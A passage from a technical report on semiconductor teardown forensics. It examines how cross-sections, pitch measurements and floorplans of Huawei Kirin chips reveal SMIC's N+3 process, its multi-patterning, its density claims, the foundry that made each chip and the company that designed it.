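| M0 | 32.5 | 65 | 130 |
| Fins | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Doubling is enough for M1, M2 and M3, though M1 is at the limit. It is not enough for M0, because the foundry would have to print lines 65 nanometres apart, which no DUV machine can do. Quadrupling is easily enough for M0, since the foundry then prints lines 130 nanometres apart.

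Variations in wire width can also indicate how a layer was patterned. Multi-patterning forms neighbouring lines in different ways, so small errors in width repeat in a regular order. After doubling, the lines fall into two alternating groups, and after quadrupling there can be four. Ahmad and Wagner saw two groups in M1 and M2. They report four in M0, but could measure them only coarsely, as widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nanometres. That alternation would also fit doubling, so the main evidence that M0 was quadrupled is its pitch.

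The fin spacing was harder to interpret. In the processor cores, the fins stand in pairs about 32 nanometres apart, and the gap between neighbouring pairs alternates between 78 and 88 nanometres. SMIC could have produced this by doubling lines printed alternately 110 and 120 nanometres apart (32 + 78 = 110 and 32 + 88 = 120), but Ahmad and Wagner thought that unusually complicated. Assuming that one pattern must serve the whole die, they also examined the fins in the eight-transistor memory and concluded that SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart and doubles them twice. The first doubling reduces the spacing to 64 nanometres and the second to 32. SMIC then removes the fins it does not need.

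The explanation is reasonable but not conclusive. Removing fins from a perfectly even 32-nanometre grid would leave gaps of 64 or 96 nanometres, but the measured gaps were 78 and 88. If the explanation is right, the real grid must be uneven. Another sequence of steps may also fit the measurements.

### Could a teardown reveal a hidden EUV machine?

Given the export controls, a Chinese chip printed with EUV light would be important news. Ahmad and Wagner claim only to distinguish "double versus quadruple patterning, not lithography wavelength", but some press coverage was less careful. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* treats the absence of EUV as a teardown finding.

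The optical limit offers one way to detect EUV. An analyst who knows the final pitch and how many lines came from each printed line can calculate the printed pitch. DUV light cannot print a pitch below 71.5 nanometres. EUV light can, because its limit is about 12 nanometres at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and the 0.55 aperture of ASML's newest machines. A layer at 40 nanometres with no sign of multi-patterning would be strong evidence of EUV, as would a layer at 32.5 nanometres that the foundry had only doubled. The coarse reading of M0 is therefore a weak point, and sharper measurements of its line widths would help to rule out simple doubling.

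Pitch measurements can't reveal EUV if the foundry uses it only for steps that don't change the pitch. Pitch doubling and quadrupling produce long parallel lines, and the foundry needs further exposures to cut them to length and to make the vertical connections between layers. It could use EUV for those exposures alone, and could do so deliberately to hide its EUV machine.

It can be hard to tell from a chip's wiring whether its process uses EUV. The Helio G99 is made on TSMC's N6 process, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* notes that TSMC uses EUV for several N6 layers. But the G99's M0, M2 and M3 wires are about 40 nanometres apart and appear to be double-patterned, so DUV could have printed all three layers.

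An ordinary-looking Chinese chip therefore doesn't prove that its maker has no EUV machine. The export controls and the effort SMIC put into patterning M0 are stronger reasons to think it made N+3 without one, and neither comes from the cross-sections. A foundry with a working EUV machine would probably have used it on M0 first, to avoid quadruple patterning. That argument assumes the foundry chose the cheapest method, so it is weaker if the foundry wanted to hide its EUV machine.

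TechInsights may be able to tell from a chip whether it was made with EUV or DUV light. The firm advertises its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* as a reconstruction of the complete set of masks and the patterning technology used at each layer. If so, its method would be valuable to anyone checking an agreement on EUV. But the firm sells the details to customers, so the public can't judge whether its conclusion comes from the silicon or from the assumption that SMIC has only DUV.

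### How wrong a measurement can be

The clearest error in the SemiAnalysis teardown is in its measurement of the G99, which was already known to be made on N6. Ahmad and Wagner measured the chip's M2 pitch at about 43 nanometres, although N6's is about 40. They attribute the difference to sparse wiring. Design software uses only as many wires as the circuit needs, and where few run side by side, the analyst is unlikely to find two at the minimum distance.

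Three nanometres is more than the difference between N+2 and N+3 in M2 (42 against 40), so an analyst who relied on that layer could assign a chip to the wrong generation. Gate pitch and M0 are safer because they differ by about 6 and 7.5 nanometres between the two generations. The G99's fins were 34 nanometres apart, while the published figure for N7, the process from which TSMC derived N6, is usually 33. The spacing was stable across the sampled region, and Ahmad and Wagner did not pursue the discrepancy.

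Sparse wiring can make a process's minimum pitch look larger than it is, but never smaller, so the smallest pitch an analyst finds is only an upper limit on that minimum. Intel's 18A process, for example, supports an M0 pitch of 32 nanometres, but Intel's shipping processors use 36. Under a rule about what a factory is able to make, this error favours the factory by making it look less capable than it is.

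A badly placed cut can do more damage, because it might produce a plausible number and go unnoticed. With a handful of cuts per die, there may be no second measurement to check it against. The cut meant for the Kirin's graphics logic landed in memory instead, and Ahmad and Wagner caught the mistake only because the rows of fins looked strange to them. That cut was still useful, since it supplied the measured memory cell and the extra evidence about the fins.

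### Is N+3 a "5 nm" process?

Before anyone had opened a Kirin 9030, some press reports called it SMIC's first 5-nanometre chip. The report that Chen reposted to the forum in November 2025 based this claim on a rumoured density of 125 million transistors per square millimetre.

On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) became the first to identify the process from the silicon, as N+3, a scaled version of SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre technology. It called N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described performance "approaching 5nm-class technology". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first is about dimensions and the second about performance, but the second makes N+3 sound more advanced.

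SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion about dimensions six months later and published the numbers. Ahmad and Wagner treat 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre as equivalent to TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5. On that scale, N+3, at 113.4, is about a fifth of the way from N6 to N5. If density is the criterion, "7-nanometre class" is the better label.

The published numbers show that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5 percent from N+2 to N+3, as much as the cell height. TechInsights had earlier described N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* mistakenly took to mean that the fin pitch and gate pitch had barely changed and that SMIC had found its gains elsewhere.

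The two rival laboratories agree on what kind of process this is, which is good evidence. They can't confirm the name in the same way. SMIC has not published a roadmap that includes these processes, so "N+3" in practice means the process that came after N+2. The "5 nm" label has remained in use since both teardowns. In October 2026, *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described China as approaching 5-nanometre class with DUV machines. Whether that is fair depends on how close "approaching" has to be, which can't be determined with a microscope.

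### Two dies in one stack

The Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026, makes density figures harder to interpret because its design, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, bonds two dies face to face and splits most of the large circuit blocks between them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, about 50 million copper connections join the dies at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres. Huawei supplied those numbers, but they are plausible. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the size of each die as 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, and a full grid at that pitch would have room for about 54 million connections.

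Huawei claims a 55 percent rise in density over the Kirin 9030 Pro, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) says the rise came "at the same process node". Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* later gave the rise as 53.5 percent, which matches the two density figures.

Neither percentage means that SMIC learned to make smaller transistors. The chip has two dies of about 120.65 square millimetres each, so it contains about 241 square millimetres of silicon on a footprint half that size. If Huawei counted the transistors on both dies and divided by the footprint, each die averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre, which is 23 percent lower than Huawei's own figure for the older chip.

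The available evidence suggests that the second die comes from an older process, which would fit a lower average. Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, had a laboratory slice the chip, and Kurnal photographed both dies. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die holds most of the computing circuits and is made on N+3, while the lower die holds mainly cache and input-output circuits and is made on N+2. Power and signals reach the upper die through some 80,000 vertical connections, which take up about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area.

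The standard-cell formula gives densities of 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 93 million for N+2. A full N+3 die stacked on a full N+2 die would therefore have 206 million per square millimetre of footprint, 82 percent more than N+3 alone. Huawei calculates density differently, so only the percentages are comparable, but its 53.5 percent increase is well below the 82 percent that stacking could achieve without any improvement in the process.

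Other companies' chips also look much denser when the count covers a whole stack. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator that stacks two TSMC dies, and got 460 million for 2026, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031. A limit on density would have to specify whether it applies to each die or to the package, because a manufacturer could exceed a package limit by stacking older dies.

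The attribution of the two dies to specific processes is still provisional. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it, and IT之家 traces it to a social-media user's reading of the die photographs. Measuring the distance between gates in a cross-section of both dies would test it. If the attribution is right, the gates should be about 57 nanometres apart in the upper die and 63 in the lower.

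## Identifying the foundry

A gate pitch of 57 nanometres in the upper die of the Kirin 9050 Pro would fit SMIC's N+3 process and TSMC's N6 equally well. Foundries often arrive at similar gate pitches because they face the same physical limits. Each pitch has to hold a gate, the insulation on both sides of it and a metal contact, and the transistor works badly if any of these is too thin. Ahmad and Wagner put the practical minimum at 48 nanometres, even with EUV machines, and note that Intel got down to about 54 without them. N+2, at 63, is only 15 nanometres above that minimum, so several companies' processes fall within a narrow range. Analysts tell them apart by the foundries' other design choices.

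### Features that differ between foundries

One choice is how many M1 wires to fit over the gates. These wires run parallel to the gates and connect points within a cell. A cell with three wires for every two gates, as in N+2 and N+3, has more room for connections than a cell with one wire per gate, as in N6. But its layout is more complicated, because wires and gates line up only at every second gate. Companies have chosen different ratios, and TSMC has switched back and forth. The table lists the processes that Ahmad and Wagner assign to each ratio.

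| Company | Three M1 wires per two gates | One M1 wire per gate |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | N+2, N+3 | – |
| TSMC | N7+, N5 family, N3B | N6, N3E |
| Intel | 10 nm / Intel 7 | Intel 4, Intel 3, 18A |
| Samsung | SF4 and SF3 families | – |

The ratio rules out N6 as the source of the Kirin 9030, but it doesn't show that SMIC made the chip. N7+ is the hardest alternative to rule out. It was TSMC's first EUV process and Huawei was its only customer, so a Huawei chip left over from before the export controls could have been made on it. N7+ belongs to the same family as N6. If it has the same gate pitch, its M1 pitch matches N+3's too, and an analyst would need another measurement, such as the M0 pitch, to tell them apart.

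A chip repeats the same memory cell millions of times, so each foundry optimises its cell by hand and gives it separate spacing rules. Designers normally use the foundry's cell, so its area and the number of fins in each transistor are a good guide to the foundry. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the memory cells in SMIC's N+2 process were unusually large for the 7-nanometre class. They estimate that the smallest cell in N+3 is close in size to those of Samsung's 7- and 5-nanometre processes and slightly smaller than that of TSMC's N7 and N6, so area alone no longer identifies SMIC.

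Foundries also differ in how they isolate transistors. Neighbouring cells in a row need an electrical break between them, which is two gate pitches wide in older processes and one in newer ones. N+3 and N6 both use the narrower break, so it can't distinguish them from each other, though it would distinguish either from an older process. The n-type and p-type transistors within each cell also need a gap between them. Intel 4 and TSMC's N3 family have cut this gap from two units of the layout grid to one, which Ahmad and Wagner list as one of SMIC's options for a future process.

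The position of the gate contact distinguishes SMIC's N+3 from TSMC's N6. SMIC puts the contact above the working part of the transistor, where it can easily short-circuit to the contacts on either side. A foundry has to develop protective layers and more selective etching before it can do this reliably, so foundries adopt it at different times.

Fin shape can support an attribution to a foundry but is too weak to establish one by itself. It depends on each foundry's etching recipe, but the difference between N+3 and N6 is small. Ahmad and Wagner give the radius of the rounded top as 0.37 of the fin's width in N+3 and 0.44 in N6. With radii of about 2 and 2.8 nanometres, the widths must be about 5.4 and 6.4 nanometres. The height-to-width ratios of 9.5 and 7.8 then give heights of roughly 51 and 50 nanometres. The fins are almost equally tall, so nearly all of the difference in shape comes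 from one nanometre of width, measured in a handful of cuts. Fin shape also changes within a company. Intel's fins were short and tapered at 22 nanometres and became taller, thinner and steeper over the next two generations.

Foundries may use different materials even when their chips have the same dimensions. Copper wires need a barrier film to stop the metal from leaking into the insulation, and foundries use different films and sometimes a different wire metal. Intel, for example, used cobalt instead of copper in the lowest wiring layers of its 10-nanometre process. Analysts can detect these differences with EDS, the X-ray method that maps chemical elements. The shape of the trench that holds the wire also varies with the etching and filling steps. In N+3, Ahmad and Wagner found that the M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom much more than those of M1 and M2, and end in a foot rich in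 barrier material. They attribute this mainly to the tight pitch.

Features at the edge of the die are easier to compare. A seal ring, a wall of stacked metal, surrounds the circuit and keeps out cracks and moisture. The foundry usually specifies its design, and customers have little reason to alter it. Foundries also put small test structures and alignment marks in the lanes between dies, and although the saw destroys most of them, fragments can survive. An optical microscope can show the larger features before anyone cuts a slice. But a foundry could easily change these features to disguise its work, since the circuit doesn't depend on their exact form. Changing the gate pitch or the M1 ratio would be harder because it would mean redesigning every standard cell.

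### What N+3 inherited from N+2

Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC shrank the gate pitch, the cell height and the three lowest wiring layers, so most of the usual measurements no longer match. The M1 ratio and the 44-nanometre M3 pitch stayed the same. Ahmad and Wagner found that the two thick top wiring layers, M12 and M13, also kept their pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres.

These matches are not all worth the same. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

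LR = P(match if the same foundry made both chips) / P(match if different foundries did).

A match with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the match favours a common origin. An M2 pitch of 40 nanometres has a ratio not far above 1, because it is close to the finest pitch that a DUV foundry can print by doubling. Any company that wants dense wiring without quadrupling will end up near it, as TSMC did with N6. The M3 pitch of 44 nanometres is better evidence, because doubling would have allowed SMIC to go lower, as TSMC did, and a company starting afresh would have had no particular reason to choose 44.

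No printing limit requires 1,920 or 4,600 nanometres either, so a match in both is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Ahmad and Wagner warn that the number and spacing of upper layers depend heavily on the chip's design, even within one process. The Helio G99, a small and cheap chip, has a coarse pitch of 850 nanometres at M9, while the Kirin 9030 keeps fine wiring up to M11. HiSilicon designed both the N+2 and the N+3 chips in this comparison, so the top layers may match partly because the same customer ordered the same arrangement. Another company's N+3 chip could lack both layers without casting doubt on its origin.

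Likelihood ratios for independent features can be multiplied, so several ordinary features together can identify a foundry even when none of them does so alone. The gate pitch, the M1 pitch and the ratio between them are not independent, because any two determine the third. An analyst who counts all three as separate features will overstate the evidence.

The result also depends on how likely each foundry was before any measurements. For a new Huawei processor, SMIC was the strong favourite because TSMC could no longer supply Huawei and no other Chinese company could make 7-nanometre chips. Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency* said this was still true of Chinese companies in March 2026. According to James in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, the press had guessed SMIC for the Kirin 9000S before any laboratory reported on it, simply because the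 phone seemed too fast for an older process. The teardown then confirmed the guess. If several Chinese foundries were plausible, the same measurements would leave more doubt.

### The reference library

All these comparisons require chips of known origin. For TSMC they are easy to find, because customers such as MediaTek openly name the process they use. SMIC is more secretive. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* pointed out that news of its first 7-nanometre chips did not come from the company. When TechInsights examined one of these chips, a Bitcoin-mining processor sold by MinerVa, it had seen no SMIC process more recent than 14-nanometre, according to Abt in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. Its reference library therefore had no SMIC chip of the same generation for comparison.

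An analyst looking at the first chip from an unfamiliar process can still rule out the known processes and find the one it most resembles. But there is always a nearest match, even when the right process is missing from the library, so the analyst also has to decide how close a match must be to identify the process. The G99's measurements were up to 3 nanometres off the expected values, which gives an idea of the tolerance needed.

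Karadağ and colleagues describe circuit-recovery software that finds standard cells by comparing parts of an image with a library of reference pictures. If the process is unknown, analysts first have to build that library from the images themselves, by hand or by searching for repeated patterns. The resulting library describes the process well but doesn't identify it by name.

A single specimen may also provide only part of the reference data for a process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls N+2 the first Chinese process of its class in which the firm had found everything a full phone processor needs, including embedded memory cells. A laboratory whose only reference chip lacks such cells can't use them for comparison.

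SMIC's entries depend on one another, so an early mistake could carry through to later ones. Analysts recognised N+3 largely as a development of N+2, which they had identified from a phone processor whose maker SMIC had not announced. SemiAnalysis called SMIC's first 7-nanometre process N+2, while Ahmad and Wagner, looking back on that report four years later, call it N+1. Nobody has shown that SMIC was the wrong company, and the inconsistent names don't suggest that it was. But two laboratories that inherit the same label can agree on it without checking it independently.

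### Electrical tests for the fab of origin

Academic researchers have also tried to identify the individual fab from a chip's electrical behaviour. No two transistors are exactly alike, and small differences in equipment and settings may give each fab's chips a characteristic spread of electrical measurements. The researchers mostly want to catch counterfeits and unauthorised production.

Wendt, Koushanfar and Potkonjak (2014), in *Techniques for foundry identification*, proposed comparing the distributions of two quantities across a chip's transistors. One is the channel length, the distance that current travels under the gate. The other is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on. They infer both quantities indirectly, with a variant of a standard logic-solving method, and then compare chips using statistics such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test takes the largest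 vertical gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of transistors in each sample with a value no greater than x. A large D suggests that the samples came from different sources. The comparison needs enough transistors and sufficiently accurate measurements, and the paper studies how both affect the rate of correct identification.

Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested the idea on real silicon in *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*. They designed a test chip and had two fabs make it on a 350-nanometre process, a technology from 1995. Fab A supplied 80 chips from one production lot, one of them defective, and Fab B supplied 80 from two lots of 40. Each chip contained 512 measurable circuits, including resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates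 that switch back and forth at a speed set by their transistors and wires.

Most of these circuits could not reliably identify the fab on their own. When Helinski and colleagues used the average resistance of wires in a single metal layer, the expected error was 41 to 46 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best single measurement, from one type of capacitor, had an expected error of 3.8 percent. A machine-learning program that combined all the measurements assigned 157 of the 159 working chips (98.7 percent) to the right fab.

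The same circuits also separated Fab B's two lots from each other, with as few as one error in 80 chips. Fab A supplied only one lot, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between A and B came from the fabs and how much would appear between any two lots. Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that three lots are too few to exclude chance. They also note that identifying a chip's fab without knowing that it must be one of two might be harder and might require data on many fabs.

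Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, instead used a commercial 65-nanometre radio chip that Texas Instruments made in two fabs. Their method needs no added circuits. It learns how one design behaves when an approved fab makes it, then tests whether another copy matches the chips from that fab. This is closer to attribution, but the two large datasets consisted of industrial measurements available to a manufacturer but not to a buyer of finished phones. A new design would also need its own set of known examples.

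Outsiders have had more success with memory chips. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) presents a cheap way to identify the manufacturer of a DRAM chip, the type used as a computer's main memory, without opening it. The tester deliberately reads the memory too quickly and examines the pattern of errors. This requires no help from the maker, but the errors reflect the chip's architecture and layout as well as its manufacture. The big memory companies design and make their own chips, so identifying the manufacturer also identifies the designer. For a processor designed by HiSilicon and made by SMIC, the test would have to separate the effects of design from those of manufacture.

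The most direct solution, which *Fab Forensics* (Bloom, Narahari and Simha) proposes, is for fabs to log information about the manufacturing process and print it on each chip for later inspection. This could help an honest fab earn its customers' trust, but a fab with something to hide would have to incriminate itself. None of this work yet offers a proven way to name the plant that made a current processor bought in a shop, since the methods need either known examples or the maker's help.

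### When one foundry copies another

The comparison is less reliable when one foundry has copied another's process, because their chips are more alike. SMIC has hired engineers from TSMC, which SemiAnalysis counts among the reasons for SMIC's rapid progress, and the MinerVa chip that SMIC made resembled TSMC's 7-nanometre products. A copied process can have the same gate pitch, cell design and even order of manufacturing steps as the original. An analyst whose library contained only TSMC's chips might then wrongly name TSMC as the foundry.

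An exact copy is hard to make, though. The second company may have different machines, and it has to adjust the etching and deposition steps until its chips work. The shapes of fins and trenches and the thickness of thin films are therefore more likely to differ than the layout. Copies also become less alike as each company develops its version. An analyst can now tell SMIC's N+3 from TSMC's N6 without relying on subtle differences, whatever SMIC learned from TSMC.

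### One process in several plants

A foundry that runs one process in two plants wants the chips to be interchangeable, so the layout rules and the seal ring are normally the same in both. Any remaining difference can identify the plant only if it is larger than the variation between lots from one plant, and the Sandia experiment shows that this variation can be measurable.

A new plant may have no obvious owner. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* cites a Financial Times report of three planned plants dedicated to making AI chips for Huawei. Their ownership was unclear, and Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans to build its own plants. If such a plant used an SMIC process, its chips would look like SMIC's regardless of who owned the plant.

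### When a foundry licenses its process

SMIC's reported licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's group would mean that a chip made on either process did not necessarily come from SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner give no source for the licensing claim.

Reuters supports part of the story. Four unnamed people told the agency that Huali Microelectronics, the Hua Hong group's contract chipmaker, was preparing a 7-nanometre process at its plant in Shanghai. Two of them said Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and three said Huawei was collaborating on the technology. Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong had acquired the capability, and its report mentions no licence from SMIC. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process, but this is an inference from the same Reuters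 report. There is reasonable evidence that a second Chinese 7-nanometre producer is on the way, but the only evidence for the licence is one uncorroborated claim.

A teardown could test whether Huali developed its process independently. If a chip known to come from Huali had a gate pitch of 63 nanometres, three M1 wires for every two gates and an M3 pitch of 44 nanometres, independent development would be hard to believe. These measurements would still not prove a licence, because Huawei works with both foundries and could have passed on the knowledge itself. The first suitable chip may come from Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors. One of Reuters' sources said that Biren was using Huali's line to make prototypes.

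The more closely SMIC's and Huali's processes match, the less a chip's dimensions help to show which company made it. If the processes are the same, each measured dimension is equally likely from either company, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and combining more such measurements still gives 1. Only traces of the equipment could then separate the two. Chinese toolmakers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier, supported Huali's development work, according to Reuters. If Huali's machines differ from SMIC's, its trenches and films may differ too, but an analyst would need confirmed chips from both companies to learn which features indicate which company.

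This problem may soon arise in practice with Huawei's chips. *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* reports that Huawei plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. TrendForce repeats this, but from the same original report. If Huali's process follows the same design rules as SMIC's, Huawei could send both foundries much the same layout. Neither the floorplan nor the pitches would then help tell their chips apart.

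A plant can also change owners while carrying on as before, so chips made just before and just after a sale would look the same. Chen (2026) reports in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* that in September 2026 Hua Hong Grace completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali.

The Kirin 9030's silicon is good evidence of which process was used, but identifying the company that made the chip also depends on dates. The phone was on sale by December 2025, and Huali had begun its 7-nanometre research only that year, so SMIC is by far the likelier maker. That argument may not hold for an N+3 chip made in 2027, and the analyst might have to report "SMIC's process, made by SMIC or a licensee".

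No public teardown evidence identifies the building where a chip was made, although governments act against individual plants. The US Commerce Department told equipment suppliers to halt shipments to two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 and Fab 8a, according to *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*. Sources believed Fab 8a was still under construction, in which case it had produced no chips to tear down.

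## Tracing who designed the chip

The silicon may show who designed a chip even if an analyst can't tell whether SMIC or Hua Hong made it. Identifying the designer takes different evidence from identifying the foundry, since a designer can use more than one foundry. HiSilicon used TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5, for the Kirin 9000, then SMIC's N+2 process for the Kirin 9000S. SMIC also makes chips for other designers, such as MinerVa's Bitcoin-mining processor. Enforcing an export rule that stops foundries from supplying a particular company, as the US rules on Huawei do, requires knowing who designed a chip.

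Analysts identify a chip's designer from choices the designer made, starting with the evidence that is easiest to collect. Gate and metal pitches are little help because all of a foundry's customers share them.

### Codes on the package and the die

The codes on a package take minutes to read. The Kirin 9000S is marked Hi36A0 and GFCV120. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes similar markings in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021, which used the TSMC-made Kirin 9000 series. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* notes that the GFCV number is different. Huawei seems to have kept Hi36A0 when it changed foundries and replaced the processor cores, so that code is evidence of the designer and the product line, but not of the foundry.

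Later codes fit this reading. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* lists the Kirin 9020 as Hi36C0 GFCV110, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series* (2026) lists the Kirin 9030 Pro as Hi36D0 GFCV100. The GFCV part looks like a version number, and different processors can share it. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 8020 Floorplan Analysis* (2025) lists the Kirin 8020 as Hi62B0 GFCV110, which has the same GFCV part as the Kirin 9020.

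The die can have its own code. TechInsights identifies the die in the Kirin 9020 as WH231203, which has nothing in common with the code on its package. One guess is that the digits are a date, 3 December 2023, about a year before the phone went on sale. Altering a die code requires changing a mask, which is harder than sanding and reprinting the surface of a package. The code can still be false, because the designer can put any text in the layout file.

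Product names can mislead too. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC made the 5-nanometre Kirin 9006C in 2020, although rumours credited SMIC when the chip appeared in a Huawei laptop. The die was identical to that of the Kirin 9000, and the package dated from the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. That week is 2035 as a four-digit code, and the same number appears on the Kirin 9050 Pro of 2026.

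### Comparing two floorplans

A floorplan comparison requires a photograph of the unknown die and one of a die whose designer is known. TechInsights sells floorplan reports that add up the areas of logic, memory, analogue circuits and external connections, and some also give a gate count. The number, size and arrangement of the blocks are usually enough to trace a design's lineage.

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with Kurnal's photograph of the Kirin 9020. The two dies have almost the same total area, but Huawei fitted more into the newer one. The last column of the table gives the change in the area of a single core, compute unit or memory array.

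| Block | Kirin 9020 | Kirin 9030 | Change in area of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest processor core, with its private cache | 1 MiB of cache | 2 MiB of cache | −7.6% |
| Largest processor core, without that cache | – | – | −21% |
| Middle processor core | 3 cores | 4 cores | about −22% |
| Graphics compute unit | 4 units | 6 units | about −28% |
| 128 KiB array in the chip-wide cache | 64 arrays | 96 arrays | −18% |
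| 32 KiB array in the largest core's cache | 32 arrays | 64 arrays | about −17% |

The two chips share specific design choices that point to a common lineage. Both have the same three tiers of Huawei's own TaiShan processor cores and the same family of Maleoon graphics units. In both, the chip-wide cache is split into four banks of 128-kibibyte arrays, and the AI processor has two types of core, which Huawei calls Lite and Tiny. Another company could make any one of these choices, but is unlikely to make all of them. Having processor cores, a graphics unit and caches in common would prove little, because all phone processors have them.

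Most parts shrank by similar amounts, which is evidence of a new process. Gate pitch multiplied by cell height fell by 18 percent between N+2 and N+3, so logic should shrink by about that much if nothing else changes. Most of the parts in the table shrank by 17 to 22 percent, although they do very different jobs. If Huawei had only improved its design, some parts would probably have shrunk a lot and others hardly at all. The even shrinkage is consistent with TechInsights' earlier identification of the new process from the silicon's structure and dimensions.

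A new floorplan does not indicate a new process. SMIC made both the Kirin 9010 and the Kirin 9020 on N+2, but TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* describes notable changes in the floorplan between them. Sohail, in *Huawei Uses SMIC’s 7nm Process For The New Kirin 9020*, reports that the 9020's die is 15 percent larger and quotes TechInsights as finding the same critical dimensions.

The measured shrink also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. An analyst who measured the largest core together with its private cache would have found a shrink of only 7.6 percent, because Huawei doubled the cache. The graphics units shrank more than the process explains, even though Huawei added hardware for ray tracing, a method of simulating light. If the process accounts for an 18 percent shrink, a better layout must have saved roughly another 12 percent of the remaining area (0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88).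 The smallest processor cores shrank less than the others, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to overhead that takes up a larger share of a small core.

A scale error in one photograph could also look like a uniform shrink, since it would change every block by the same factor. A false 18 percent reduction in area would require a scale error of about 9 percent in length, which measuring the outside of the die would reveal.

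Some blocks change appearance from one generation to the next. In the Kirin 9020, each bank of the cache shared by the larger cores had 16 arrays of 128 kibibytes and 16 of 32 kibibytes. In the Kirin 9030, each bank has 48 arrays of 64 kibibytes. An analyst who compared only that cache might have concluded that the chips were unrelated. An analyst could also wrongly conclude that the middle core's design had not changed, because it looks almost the same apart from its size. But it does 17 percent more integer work per clock cycle, and Ahmad and Wagner take such gains as a sign of changes to the core's internal design.

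The labels on an annotated die photograph are the annotator's interpretation, since the blocks rarely carry names. A photograph published by Notebookcheck labels the Kirin 9030's cores TaiShan V124, while Ahmad and Wagner call them Prime, Middle and Tiny. Both sets of labels refer to the same company's cores, but someone compiling a database could record them as different designs if they treated the labels as measurements.

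### Reused blocks and cell styles

Designers often license blocks from other companies, so the same block can appear in rivals' chips. According to the market-research firm Yole Group, Huawei's Kirin 9000 had four Cortex-A77 processor cores, four Cortex-A55 cores and a 24-core Mali graphics unit, all designed by the British company Arm. MediaTek's Helio G99 also contains Cortex-A55 cores. An A55 is therefore almost no evidence of who designed the rest of the chip. The TaiShan cores in later Kirins are much better evidence, as long as only Huawei uses them.

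Suppliers license circuit blocks in two forms. Some describe the block in code, which each customer turns into its own layout, so the same block can look different in two chips. Others provide a finished layout for one manufacturing process. Two chips that contain an identical block of this second kind probably share a block supplier and a process, but they may have different designers.

Moving a design to a new process also changes how it looks. N+3 has different cell dimensions and wiring from N+2, so HiSilicon could not reuse its old layout. Software had to place the cells again, and even two runs from the same source code can arrange them differently. An exact cell-for-cell match is therefore strong evidence that two dies came from one layout file, while a mismatch is only weak evidence that the designs are unrelated.

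The arrangement of large blocks is more likely to survive a move to another foundry, because engineers choose much of it themselves, but it can also change. Between the Kirin 9000 and the 9000S, Huawei replaced Arm's cores with its own, changed the floorplan, and cut the AI processor from two Lite cores and one Tiny to one of each. Its Ascend 910 accelerator also has different layouts for TSMC and SMIC.

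An exact match can identify the foundry as well as the designer, because a layout made for one process won't work on another. The Kirin 9006C was easy to identify because its die was identical to that of a chip known to come from TSMC. Measurements of its dimensions confirmed the N5 process.

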